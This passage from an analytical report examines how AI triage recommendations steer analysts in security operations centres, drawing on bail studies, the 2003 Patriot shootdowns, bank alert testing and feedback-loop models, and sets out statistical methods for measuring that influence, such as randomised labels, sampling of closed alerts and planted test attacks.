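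Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions before and after the law in about 131,000 cases. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. High-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, saw no similar rise.

Part of that increase may still have come from information. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To narrow the estimate, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, whose predicted risk was nearly the same:

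- After the law, judges were 12.7 points more likely to be lenient to defendants just below the line.
- Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because officers called one group "moderate" and the other "high".
- The difference, 6.2 points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation. Judges were lenient to 16% of those just above the line, so this is a rise of about 40%.

That estimate is too high if some judges ignored the risk levels before the law. Albright checked this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges seemed to have used the levels in about 80% of cases there before the law. Adjusting for the other cases gives a range of 30 to 40% for marginal cases (those near the line). The pre-law estimate is noisy because it covers less than three months.

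Albright also separates the accuracy of a score from the choice of where to draw the line. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Legislators recommended leniency for scores below 14 points, which was much more lenient than what judges were already doing. A cutoff of 4 would have matched existing practice. A security vendor makes the same kind of choice when it decides that a score of 60, and not 85, brings up "disable the account", and a buyer who checks only the accuracy of the scores will miss that choice.

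### Why judges may have followed the advice

Judges who already knew the risk level still changed their decisions, so the recommendations apparently did more than inform them. Albright suggests that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release, so part of the blame falls on whoever wrote the recommendation.

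The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The recommendation was part of a state law, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature. The law also made leniency the option judges didn't have to justify, which may have mattered in a phone call of a few minutes.

Security work differs from bail in ways that could change both the size and direction of the effect. A judge who detains a harmless person rarely learns of the mistake, because someone in jail cannot show that they would have behaved well. An analyst who disables a payroll account on payday will hear about it within minutes, while a missed attack may stay hidden for months. Analysts may therefore want a recommendation that justifies acting more than one that justifies holding back. A vendor's recommendation also has less authority than a state law, and some employers won't accept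 it as an excuse. No comparable measurement exists for SOCs, so the 30 to 40% figure is not a forecast for them. Still, the Kentucky result makes it hard to argue that a recommendation is harmless merely because the analyst could already see the score.

### When it is costly to disagree

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what follows if people suffer a personal penalty for mistakes they make by going against advice. They give two reasons to expect such a penalty. Courts, employers and auditors look harder at a bad outcome when someone departed from a recommendation. People may also treat the recommended action as their starting point, and psychologists have found that people weigh losses from a starting point more heavily than equal gains.

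In the payroll case, let disabling the account needlessly cost the company *c*, and let leaving a real attack alone cost it *m*. By the same reasoning as for the review cut-off, an analyst with no advice should disable the account when the probability of an attack is above

*c*/(*c* + *m*)

Now suppose the tool recommends disabling, and the analyst expects extra blame *d* for leaving the account open if the attack turns out to be real. The threshold falls to

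*c*/(*c* + *m* + *d*)

With *c* = 1, *m* = 4 and *d* = 5, the probability above which the analyst disables the account falls from 20% to 10%. At a probability of 15%, disabling the account costs the company 0.85 on average (0.85 × 1), and leaving it open costs 0.60 (0.15 × 4). The analyst still disables it, because the analyst's own expected cost of leaving it open is 1.35 (0.15 × 9).

Advice to leave an account open distorts decisions in the same way. If the analyst expects extra blame of 3 for needlessly disabling the account against that advice, the threshold for disabling it rises to (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 4), or 50%. The analyst then leaves the account open even when the login has a 40% chance of being an attack.

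An analyst who is certain of the answer isn't afraid of making a mistake and can still overrule the tool. The distortion affects doubtful cases, where the analyst has some relevant knowledge but no proof. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this distortion can make giving a recommendation worse than giving none.

They suggest that the tool make the more distorting recommendation less often, or withhold advice when it is unsure. An analyst who sees a message such as "no recommendation" can still infer that the tool's estimate is in the middle range, but has no advice to depart from and can go back to the 20% threshold. If people treat a high risk score as a recommendation, it may even be better to hide middling scores. But hiding a score removes information, so an analyst who felt no pressure to agree with the tool would be worse off.

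Withholding a recommendation works in the model because the decision-maker can't be blamed for going against advice that was never given. A SOC would lose this benefit if its managers treated "no recommendation" as a warning and later asked why the analyst had not acted on it.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes a later online experiment by the same researchers, in which 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants could see which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had access only to the applicant's personality type. Role and type together determined whether an applicant was good. All engineering applicants were good, so participants needed help only with those for sales and communications.

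| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's own best decision, always given | 76.2% |
| The same, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications, always given | 81.6% |
| The same, withheld for some types | 80.1% |

Withholding some advice worked better than simply giving people the algorithm's best decisions. The highest score came from an algorithm that always gave advice designed for the cases where people were unsure, but its lead over the version that withheld some of that advice could be due to chance.

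The best advice for participants would have led to worse decisions if the algorithm had acted alone. It recommended rejecting one personality type even though most applicants of that type were good, because most of those outside engineering were bad. Participants could ignore this recommendation for engineers, and often did. A SOC could likewise design recommendations for the incidents its analysts get wrong, even if the tool would then score lower when tested without the analysts.

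Participants faced no penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't test whether blame distorts decisions. They also had a chart showing how role and personality determined ability, but analysts have no such chart for attacks.

### When fewer choices help

If a tool is better than the person at judging responses, restricting the choice can improve results. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a computer game. In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds in which fire spread across a forest of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile. An AI agent scored all the burning tiles, and the software faded the low-scoring ones so that players couldn't select them.

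The number of choices varied from turn to turn. The software put the agent's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, added a small random amount to all but the best, and kept every tile within a set margin of the best score. The person therefore got a choice only when another option scored close to the best. In the payroll case, suppose disabling the account scores 1, resetting the password 0.95, ending the session 0.6 and doing nothing 0. Ignoring the random amount, a margin of 0.1 leaves two options. If the password reset scored 0.8, only disabling the account would be left.

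With the best margin, about 0.1, players did 29.65% better than unaided players, who could choose any burning tile. The game's reward depends on how many tiles catch fire, so they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles. They also did 2.31% better than the agent playing alone, which implies that the agent alone would have beaten unaided players by about 28%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from the agent's skill, and the players' choices added a little.

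Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy task and say that real tasks need their own studies. Three features of the game made narrowing easier than it would be in a SOC. The agent and the players had the same goal. The agent's options included every useful move, whereas the right response to an unusual attack may be one the tool cannot propose, such as phoning the bank. The game also showed the result of every move, so the researchers could try many margins and keep the best one. A SOC often doesn't find out whether a different response would have worked better.

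This result fits the model of proposal power because of the shared goal. If the tool's scoring had favoured 4 on the containment scale, an analyst who could only accept or refuse would have got exactly the response they wanted.

### How good overrides are

Overrides show that people still have a choice, but overriding may not improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode an algorithm's advice to release or detain. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, the overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

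Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A simple count of failures would have been unfair to lenient judges, who see more failures because they release more people. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated it from the records of other judges. The court assigned cases almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants.

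The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a count of overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

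These findings complicate the case against pressure to agree. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, that pressure does harm because it stops people from using what they know. But if most people use their knowledge badly, the pressure may improve their decisions while making those of the best 10% worse.

SOC analysts may be better or worse than these judges. The university analysts who recognised harmless network tunnels on their own campus had the kind of local knowledge that helped the best judges. An analyst who disables every account with a foreign login for a week after a fraud scare is more like the other judges. Both kinds of override look the same in a count, so a manager who wants to know which kind a SOC produces has to check what happened in the cases.

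### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, during the war in Iraq, the crew of a Patriot battery in Kuwait faced a real time limit and a default that seemed terrible to them. Patriot is a US system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. The battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people on board.

According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on radar equipment. The software had compared the jet's descent with criteria broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.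 The jet also didn't answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal, most likely because of a power fault that its crew didn't know about.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 radar tracks. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

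In terms of the containment scale, the crew had a proposal and a default, which was to hold fire. If the symbol on the display was right, holding fire could mean a direct hit on their own battery. In fact, it would have let a friendly jet land. The display strengthened the case for firing by making the default look far worse than it was.

The crew also had little chance to look for a third option. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. The inquiry considered that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the jet as friendly. It listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it meant the crew's isolation from headquarters, not software that fired by itself.

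Patriot has automatic and semi-automatic modes, according to an essay from the think tank CNAS (2017). The British summary doesn't specify which mode was in use, but it says the crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, described the operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". It judged this protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the actual conditions. Although a person made the launch decision, the procedures and training had made firing the expected response.

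*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The crew would presumably have had more to explain if it had held fire against the symbol and lost the battery.

Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the war, killing one person, after the software classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007) reviewed both cases for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on in the war (18%) were friendly aircraft.

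That 18% is partly a base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. Enemy missiles were so rare that two fatal errors, about one per 20,000 flights, made friendly aircraft a large share of the targets.

Hawley found that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying what it tracked. The crews' training did not cover this problem, and the Army's inquiry criticised that training for favouring rote drills over judgement. Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do.

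The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. But more control takes time, and quick firing had also saved lives. Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. They intercepted at least eight, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

A SOC facing fast-spreading ransomware may have little more time than the Patriot crew had. But somebody set the ten-minute limit for the payroll login on a settings page, and that person can lengthen it or change what happens when it runs out.

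## Measuring how far the tool steers decisions

A SOC has to compare similar incidents that the tool presented differently to find out whether a red label or a ticked box changes its decisions. Everyday records rarely allow this comparison. Banstola and colleagues warn that the university's analysts chose which tickets to bring to the Companion and may have picked those they expected it to handle well. A few analysts also supplied most of the tickets. The analysts' frequent agreement with the Companion therefore doesn't show how often they would agree with it across the whole queue.

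Better evidence requires recording what analysts see, varying it at random, checking the alerts the tool closed, and having some analysts judge cases before they see the tool's assessment.

### Record what analysts saw

For each incident, the log should include:

- its place in the queue, and whether that place was on the first screen
- the label, score, explanation and proposed response, and any option the tool had already selected
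- any alerts the tool closed, merged or suppressed, with the rule or score responsible
- the versions of the model, prompt and detection rules, and the settings in force, including the cut-off
- when the analyst opened the incident, how far into the shift that was, and what they decided

The SOC has to save the order of alerts as it appears to analysts. Microsoft retrains its ranking daily and keeps some of the weights secret, so a customer can't work out months later what order an analyst saw.

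Tools change during use, so it matters which version a measurement covers. The Companion's prompt, model and connections to other systems changed during the university study, so its agreement rates are averages over several versions. A SOC that pools its data this way may not notice when an update makes the tool worse.

Banks that monitor transactions for money laundering already keep some of these records. In *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021), the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tells banks to document their detection scenarios, thresholds and underlying assumptions. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, describes in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) how it tested whether such documents were accurate. It rebuilt banks' rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting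 alerts with those from the live systems. Most of the rules worked as intended. A SOC can similarly test its suppression rules by running them on a saved day of alerts and checking that only the expected ones disappear.

### Randomise the order and the labels

Microsoft's analysts opened the tool's preferred incidents more often, but those incidents were also higher in the queue. Random swaps can separate the two effects. Take two neighbouring incidents from the middle of the queue, one in the last place on the first screen and one just below it. Before anyone sees the queue, the software swaps them with a probability of one half. After many such pairs, the shares that analysts investigate might look like this (the numbers are invented):

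| | In the upper place | In the lower place |
|---|---|---|
| Incident the tool ranked higher | 30% | 20% |
| Incident the tool ranked lower | 28% | 18% |

Analysts in this SOC choose mostly by position. Moving either incident up one place raises its chance of investigation by 10 percentage points. When each is shown in the same place, the tool's preferred incident is only 2 percentage points more likely to be investigated than the other.

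The number of cases needed in each group depends on the two rates the SOC wants to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size (the power). For a rise from 20% to 30%,

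*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Detecting smaller effects takes far more cases. If moving up one place raised investigation only from 28% to 30%, the SOC would need about 8,100 cases per group. This is why the edge of the screen is a good place to swap incidents. Elsewhere, the SOC may have to swap incidents several places apart.

To test the effect of labels, the software hides the severity label and verdict on a random share of incidents and keeps their position and evidence the same. The phishing trial separated order from verdicts in a similar way, using different groups of analysts. If a SOC hides labels on only 10% of incidents, it needs about 145 incidents without labels and 1,300 with them to detect the same rise from 20% to 30%. A team that reads 200 incidents a day would have enough in just over a week if all of them were eligible.

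Randomising incidents is better than randomising analysts. If only half the analysts get labels, any other difference between the two groups can look like an effect of the tool. In the phishing trial, analysts with at most a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, so Bono had to adjust for experience. Decisions by the same analyst also tend to be similar, so each one adds less information. If each analyst handles 30 cases and the correlation between those cases is 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, from 290 per group to about 710.

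Some analysts will find a hidden label anyway, perhaps in another product. Their cases should stay in the group the software assigned them to, because removing them would bring back the selection problem that randomising solved.

McLaughlin and Spiess separate the decision a person would make without a recommendation from whether a recommendation changes it. In the earlier payroll example, 35 in 100 analysts disabled the account without the tool's prompting and 60 in 100 did so with it. If the prompting never makes anyone less likely to disable the account, 35 would disable it regardless, 40 would leave it open regardless, and 25 change their decision because of the tool. But if some analysts distrust the tool and do the opposite, 25 is a net figure, which could combine 30 analysts who moved towards the recommendation with 5 who moved away from it.

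A SOC should also check whether the changed decisions were better by comparing the accuracy of analysts alone, the tool alone, and the two together. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review of 53 papers that reported all three measures, in which people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16.

A live trial needs safeguards so that it doesn't delay the response to a real attack:

- Leave out the top of the queue, critical machines, any incident with signs of an attack in progress, and any with an automatic response waiting.
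- Swap only incidents with similar scores.
- Hide the tool's opinion but never the evidence, and restore the label if nobody has opened the incident within a set time, such as 30 minutes.
- Give the shift leader the original queue and a way to stop the trial at once.
- Tell analysts that a trial is running and what it may change, but not which incidents it affects.

These exclusions leave the most urgent incidents untested. To cover them, the SOC can put similar old incidents with known outcomes into a practice queue and vary how it presents them.

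Ndichu and colleagues recommend evaluating rankings shift by shift, at the number of incidents analysts can handle in a day. They also define a measure of tiredness, an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy later. With randomised labels, a SOC can check whether tired analysts also follow the tool more closely.

### Review a sample of closed alerts

Random swaps and hidden labels can't measure the effect of the cut-off, because analysts never see the alerts below it. Someone has to review a random sample of those alerts. If a share *p* of closed alerts are really attacks, the chance of finding none in *n* random reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if reviewers find no attacks in 300 randomly chosen alerts, as many as 1% of the closed alerts could still be attacks. For a tool that closes 10,000 alerts a day, that would be 100 missed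 attack alerts daily.

Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean reviews, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. If only 1 in 10,000 alerts is an attack, a tool that closed every alert unread would still meet that standard. It would also pass the 300-review check 97% of the time.

Reviewers also miss attacks. If they recognise only 80% of them, the upper limit after 300 reviews that find none rises from 1% to 1.25%. Reviewers should not know that the tool closed the alerts, since the analysts in the phishing trial missed far more attacks when the agent had labelled them harmless. The SOC can mix closed alerts into the ordinary queue without marking them.

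Reviews are more productive near the cut-off, where the tool was least sure. Suppose that 500 of the day's 10,000 closed alerts scored just below the cut-off and 9,500 scored far below it, and that the SOC reviews 150 from each group. If it finds three attacks in the first group, it can estimate that ten of the 500 were attacks, which is a reason to consider lowering the cut-off. But if it finds none in the second group, up to 2% of the 9,500 alerts, or 190, could still be attacks.

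Sampling near the line therefore misses the mistakes the tool makes with high confidence. To find those, the SOC can take extra samples from closures with a known weakness, such as those made after every search came back empty or by a suppression rule that nobody has checked for a year. It should also keep a small random sample of all closures, because nobody will have thought of every weakness.

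### How banks and lawyers check what they discard

Banks face a similar problem with transactions that seem too ordinary to investigate. They usually use above-the-line and below-the-line testing, which CBUAE describes as raising and lowering a rule's threshold in a test environment and measuring the output. HKMA reports that one bank has a system much like a triage tool. A machine-learning model scores each alert, and the bank closes the low-risk ones, subject to sample checks, and tracks the percentage closed wrongly.

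U.S. Bank ran such tests and then ignored the results. It set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month and capped the six queries that generated the most alerts. From 2007, investigators reviewed samples of alerts from just below the limits. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank kept the caps, which let it employ fewer investigators, and stopped the testing in April 2012.

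The earlier cut-off formula shows why that figure was bad. If half the alerts just below the line deserve a report, 1/(1 + *r*) is 0.5 and *r* is 1, so the bank was acting as if missing a suspicious transaction did no more harm than a needless review.

Below-the-line tests sample from just below the alert threshold, so they can't be relied on to find alerts that were suppressed for other reasons. U.S. Bank also had a rule that blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been worth investigating, and those alerts could have been far above the threshold. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty against the bank for these and other violations.

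A SOC will usually need larger samples than the bank did. If the scores are accurate, about 4 in 100 alerts just below the 4% cut-off in the earlier staffing example should be attacks. The SOC would have to review about 75 of these alerts for a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. Finding no attacks in several hundred alerts would suggest that the scores near the cut-off are too high, and finding dozens would suggest that they are too low.

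Three US bank regulators revised their advice on models in April 2026. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The replacement, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and validating vendors' products even when the vendor keeps the code and data private. But it is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which many new triage tools use.

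Lawyers use a version of this test called an elusion test. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers often use search terms to find them among hundreds of thousands of emails. In the test, they review a random sample of the null set, meaning the documents that the search didn't pick out and those that reviewers judged irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

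In the patent case *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, the court appointed Philip Favro to settle disputes over emails. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, from July 2023, calls elusion testing a standard quality check. Deal Genius had reviewed a sample of 2,397 documents and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro applied that rate to the full null set of 662,502 documents and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two relevant documents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

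Two months before the order, Deal Genius had also run an extra search term that O2COOL proposed. It turned up 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro concluded that the low elusion rate might be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search.

Deal Genius had reviewed only about 1 document in 250. A properly drawn sample of that size would have missed all 28 roughly nine times out of ten, so their absence was weak support for Favro's doubts about the test. A well-chosen search, however, found them immediately. A SOC can likewise search its closed alerts for a particular pattern, such as every foreign sign-in to an account that later began forwarding mail to an outside address.

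*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that lawyers can overestimate recall if they sample only the discarded documents. It recommends also sampling the documents that people reviewed. The same applies to alerts. Suppose a SOC caught eight attacks and estimates that its tool closed two others. Its recall appears to be 80%, but if analysts also read and dismissed six more attacks, the true figure is 50%.

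### Plant test attacks

A SOC that plants its own attacks knows how many there were to find. In *SAIBERSOC*, Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) compare a SOC to LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. Both look for rare, unpredictable events without a list of what they missed, and both can test themselves with artificial ones.

The SAIBERSOC software stores recorded network traffic from different phases of an attack. It joins these recordings into a complete attack, adapts the addresses to the organisation's network, and feeds the traffic to the SOC's sensors. The SOC's products then raise alerts as they would for a real attack. Analysts don't know the attack's timing, type or target in advance, and the software compares their report with the attack it injected.

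Rosso and colleagues tested the method on a real university SOC's systems, with 124 students as analysts. The students worked with either a good or a poor configuration and faced two planted attacks. The method detected the difference in accuracy between the configurations and found no difference where none was expected. Results from students don't show how well professionals would do, but they suggest that planted attacks can reveal the effect of a small change in settings.

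Planting attacks also takes much less work than reviewing closed alerts at random. If a SOC plants 30 attacks and the tool passes all 30 to analysts, then by the 3/*n* rule the tool probably closes fewer than 10% of attacks of that kind. Where 1 in 10,000 alerts is an attack, a 10% miss rate means about 1 closed alert in 100,000 is a missed attack. Showing the same thing by random sampling would require reviewing about 300,000 closed alerts and finding no attacks.

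The results also show where attacks get missed. In a hypothetical test with 40 planted attacks, the tool closes 6 before an analyst reads them and ranks 8 too low for anyone to open, and analysts open and dismiss another 5. The SOC catches 21, and the tool's filtering and ranking account for 14 of the 19 misses.

The main weakness is that the results apply only to attacks like the planted ones. Canale's tuned detection rules did much worse on attack types he wrote after the tuning, so someone who hasn't worked on the tool should write at least some of the tests. The SOC should also keep planted cases out of the data used to tune the tool. Someone outside the shift needs the list of planted attacks and the authority to stop a response before it disables a real account.

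Planted attacks also let a SOC test what analysts do when the tool is wrong, without putting a false label on a real incident. Bono made false verdicts convincing by reusing explanations from similar harmless emails. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

### Ask for a judgement before showing the tool's

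A SOC that randomises labels can measure a label's average effect, but not which analysts would have decided otherwise on a given case. To see this directly, it can have analysts give a verdict before they see the tool's, then count decision reversals, the cases where they change their verdict afterwards.

Suppose analysts' first verdicts differ from the tool's in 60 old or planted cases where the SOC knows the right answer. The tool is right in 40 of these cases and wrong in 20. If analysts switch to the tool's verdict in 30 of the 40 and 4 of the 20, they are using its advice with some judgement. If they switch in 30 of the 40 and 15 of the 20, they follow the tool 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong.

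Asking analysts for a first verdict may make some examine the evidence more carefully than usual and make others reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. The switching rate may therefore understate the tool's usual influence. To check, the SOC can randomly choose which cases need a first verdict and compare the final decisions with those on cases where analysts saw the tool's verdict from the start.

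The comparison also covers only the cases that analysts receive. If these all come from the top of the queue, the results won't measure how filtering and ranking steer decisions. Some cases should therefore come from further down the queue and from the closed alerts.

### What a low override rate can mean

Managers often rely on the override rate because their software already counts it. A rate of 2% could come from an excellent tool, from a team that doesn't pay attention, or from an override button that takes too much effort to use. The other measures can tell these apart, as in this invented example of three SOCs:

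| | Excellent tool | Inattentive team | Costly override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides in normal work | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Decisions that differ from the tool's view when analysts can't see it | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| Planted wrong verdicts that analysts override | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| The same, when an override takes one click | 80% | 15% | 75% |

The second row distinguishes the excellent tool from the other two, but it isn't enough to fault those two. Analysts whose own verdicts differ from the tool's in 15% of cases may be wrong in most of those cases, and so right to follow its advice when they have it. The planted wrong verdicts are a better test because the SOC knows that analysts should override them.

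The last row distinguishes errors that analysts miss from errors they notice but don't override because of the effort. To measure it, the SOC can remove the typed reason and extra clicks required for an override on a random half of the planted cases. In the third SOC, analysts notice most of the errors but don't think an override is worth the trouble.

If a tool were excellent but its analysts were inattentive, the SOC would have a low override rate and good results until the tool missed an attack it couldn't recognise. Only the planted errors would reveal the inattention before then.

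The important measure is how much more often analysts override wrong verdicts than right ones. Analysts who override 80% of planted wrong verdicts and 1% of right ones are a useful check on the tool, while analysts who override 15% and 14% are overriding almost at random. A higher overall override rate is not a sensible target, since most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm made worse decisions than it did.

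## How initiative moves to the tool over time

A SOC that measures steering in a tool's first month may get a different result two years later, even if nobody has changed the settings. By then the tool has retrained, the analysts have got used to it, and the team may have changed size. Each of these changes can let the tool determine more of what the SOC investigates.

### How the shift happens

Some triage tools learn from analysts' past decisions. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes one that uses long-term trends to learn local context, such as that a class of alert is often harmless on a network full of scanners but likely to be malicious on a quieter one. This is a sensible way to capture what a team knows, but the tool learns only from what analysts decided, and those analysts may have been hurried, wrong or already following a tool. Analysts at the university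 SOC often reused the Companion's text in their reports, so a model trained on those reports would be trained partly on an earlier model's output.

Analysts then see mainly what the tool surfaces, so most of their new decisions concern alerts it already ranks highly. The alerts it buries get no verdict. Estimates of how many alerts go unread vary widely:

- 28%, in a survey of 250 security professionals by the vendor Prophet Security, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026)
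- 55%, in a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, as reported by Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC, but trust is still lacking*
- about 60%, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) that argues a vendor's case

All three figures help to sell AI triage, and they differ too much for any of them to be reliable. More usefully, 60% of respondents to Prophet's survey said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a material incident. So people do sometimes find out what an unread alert led to, but mostly when the damage becomes visible. If an attacker quietly reads the payroll clerk's mail for a year, the closed alert still looks harmless.

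Staffing can make the shift hard to reverse. In the earlier example, a team that read 200 alerts a day had a cut-off of 4%, which implied that a missed attack was 24 times as bad as a needless review. Suppose the SOC raises the cut-off to 8%, so only 100 alerts a day get through, and the manager stops replacing analysts who leave. The implied ratio falls to 1/0.08 − 1 = 11.5. Going back to 4% would then produce twice as many alerts as the remaining analysts can read.

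U.S. Bank's caps on alerts likewise let it employ fewer investigators, but figures on how often SOCs do something similar are hard to find. Many practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described economic pressure to adopt language models, but that isn't evidence of staff cuts.

### A model with two types of alert

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In the model, an officer visits one of two areas each day. The more incidents an area has on record, the more likely the officer is to go there. Any crime the officer finds goes into the record, while the unvisited area adds nothing.

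The same model works for alerts. Suppose the two types are foreign sign-ins and new mail-forwarding rules, and that one in ten alerts of either type comes from an attack. (The real rate is far lower, but this keeps the numbers small.) The team reviews 80 alerts a week, and the tool divides them between the two types in proportion to the attacks found so far in each. Because a former analyst took an interest in foreign sign-ins, the record starts with six attacks from sign-ins and two from forwarding rules. The table shows average results, with sign-ins first in each pair.

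| Week | Reviews | Record afterwards | Reviews, with correction | Record afterwards, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 20 | 12 / 4 | 60 / 20 | 7.5 / 3.5 |
| 2 | 60 / 20 | 18 / 6 | 55 / 25 | 9.2 / 5.2 |
| 3 | 60 / 20 | 24 / 8 | 51 / 29 | 11.1 / 7.1 |
| 4 | 60 / 20 | 30 / 10 | 49 / 31 | 13.0 / 9.0 |
| 10 | 60 / 20 | 66 / 22 | 44 / 36 | 24.8 / 20.8 |

Without the correction, the record after ten weeks contains 88 attacks, three quarters of them from foreign sign-ins. A manager would reasonably take this as strong evidence that foreign sign-ins are the bigger danger. All the attacks were real, but the three-to-one ratio is entirely due to the former analyst's interest in sign-ins.

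Chance can also move the ratio. If the tool picks one alert at a time and updates after each attack it finds, as in the policing model, the share of reviews that go to sign-ins settles at a random value in the long run. That value follows a Beta(6, 2) distribution, which depends only on the starting counts. It has about a 7% chance of being within five points of the correct 50%, and about a 15% chance of being above 90%.

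A ranked queue skews the record more than this proportional split does. If the tool puts every sign-in above every forwarding rule, and the team never gets past the first 80 alerts, the record after ten weeks is 86 to 2.

Ensign and colleagues also proved that if one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. This happens very slowly, because each time the first area's record grows by 1%, the second's grows by about 1.1%. If the two started level, the first area's record would have to grow about 3.5 billion times (9¹⁰) before the second got 90% of the visits. The shift is faster when the crime rates differ more or old records fade. In a simulation based on crime data from Oakland, California, in which each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, the model came to send all patrols to the area with the most recorded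 incidents, although the correct share was 56.7%. For a SOC whose alert types are about equally dangerous, the more realistic worry is that an accidental starting ratio never goes away.

The correction is to discard some of the attacks found, mostly from the alert type that gets the most reviews, before the tool learns from them. The tool keeps each attack with a probability equal to the share of reviews that went to the other type. In week 1, sign-ins get 75% of reviews, so the tool counts a quarter of the six attacks found there and three quarters of the two found from forwarding rules. Each comes to 1.5 on average, so both types gain equally, and by week 10 the share of reviews spent on sign-ins has fallen to 55%. The SOC still responds to every attack, because the correction affects only what the tool learns.

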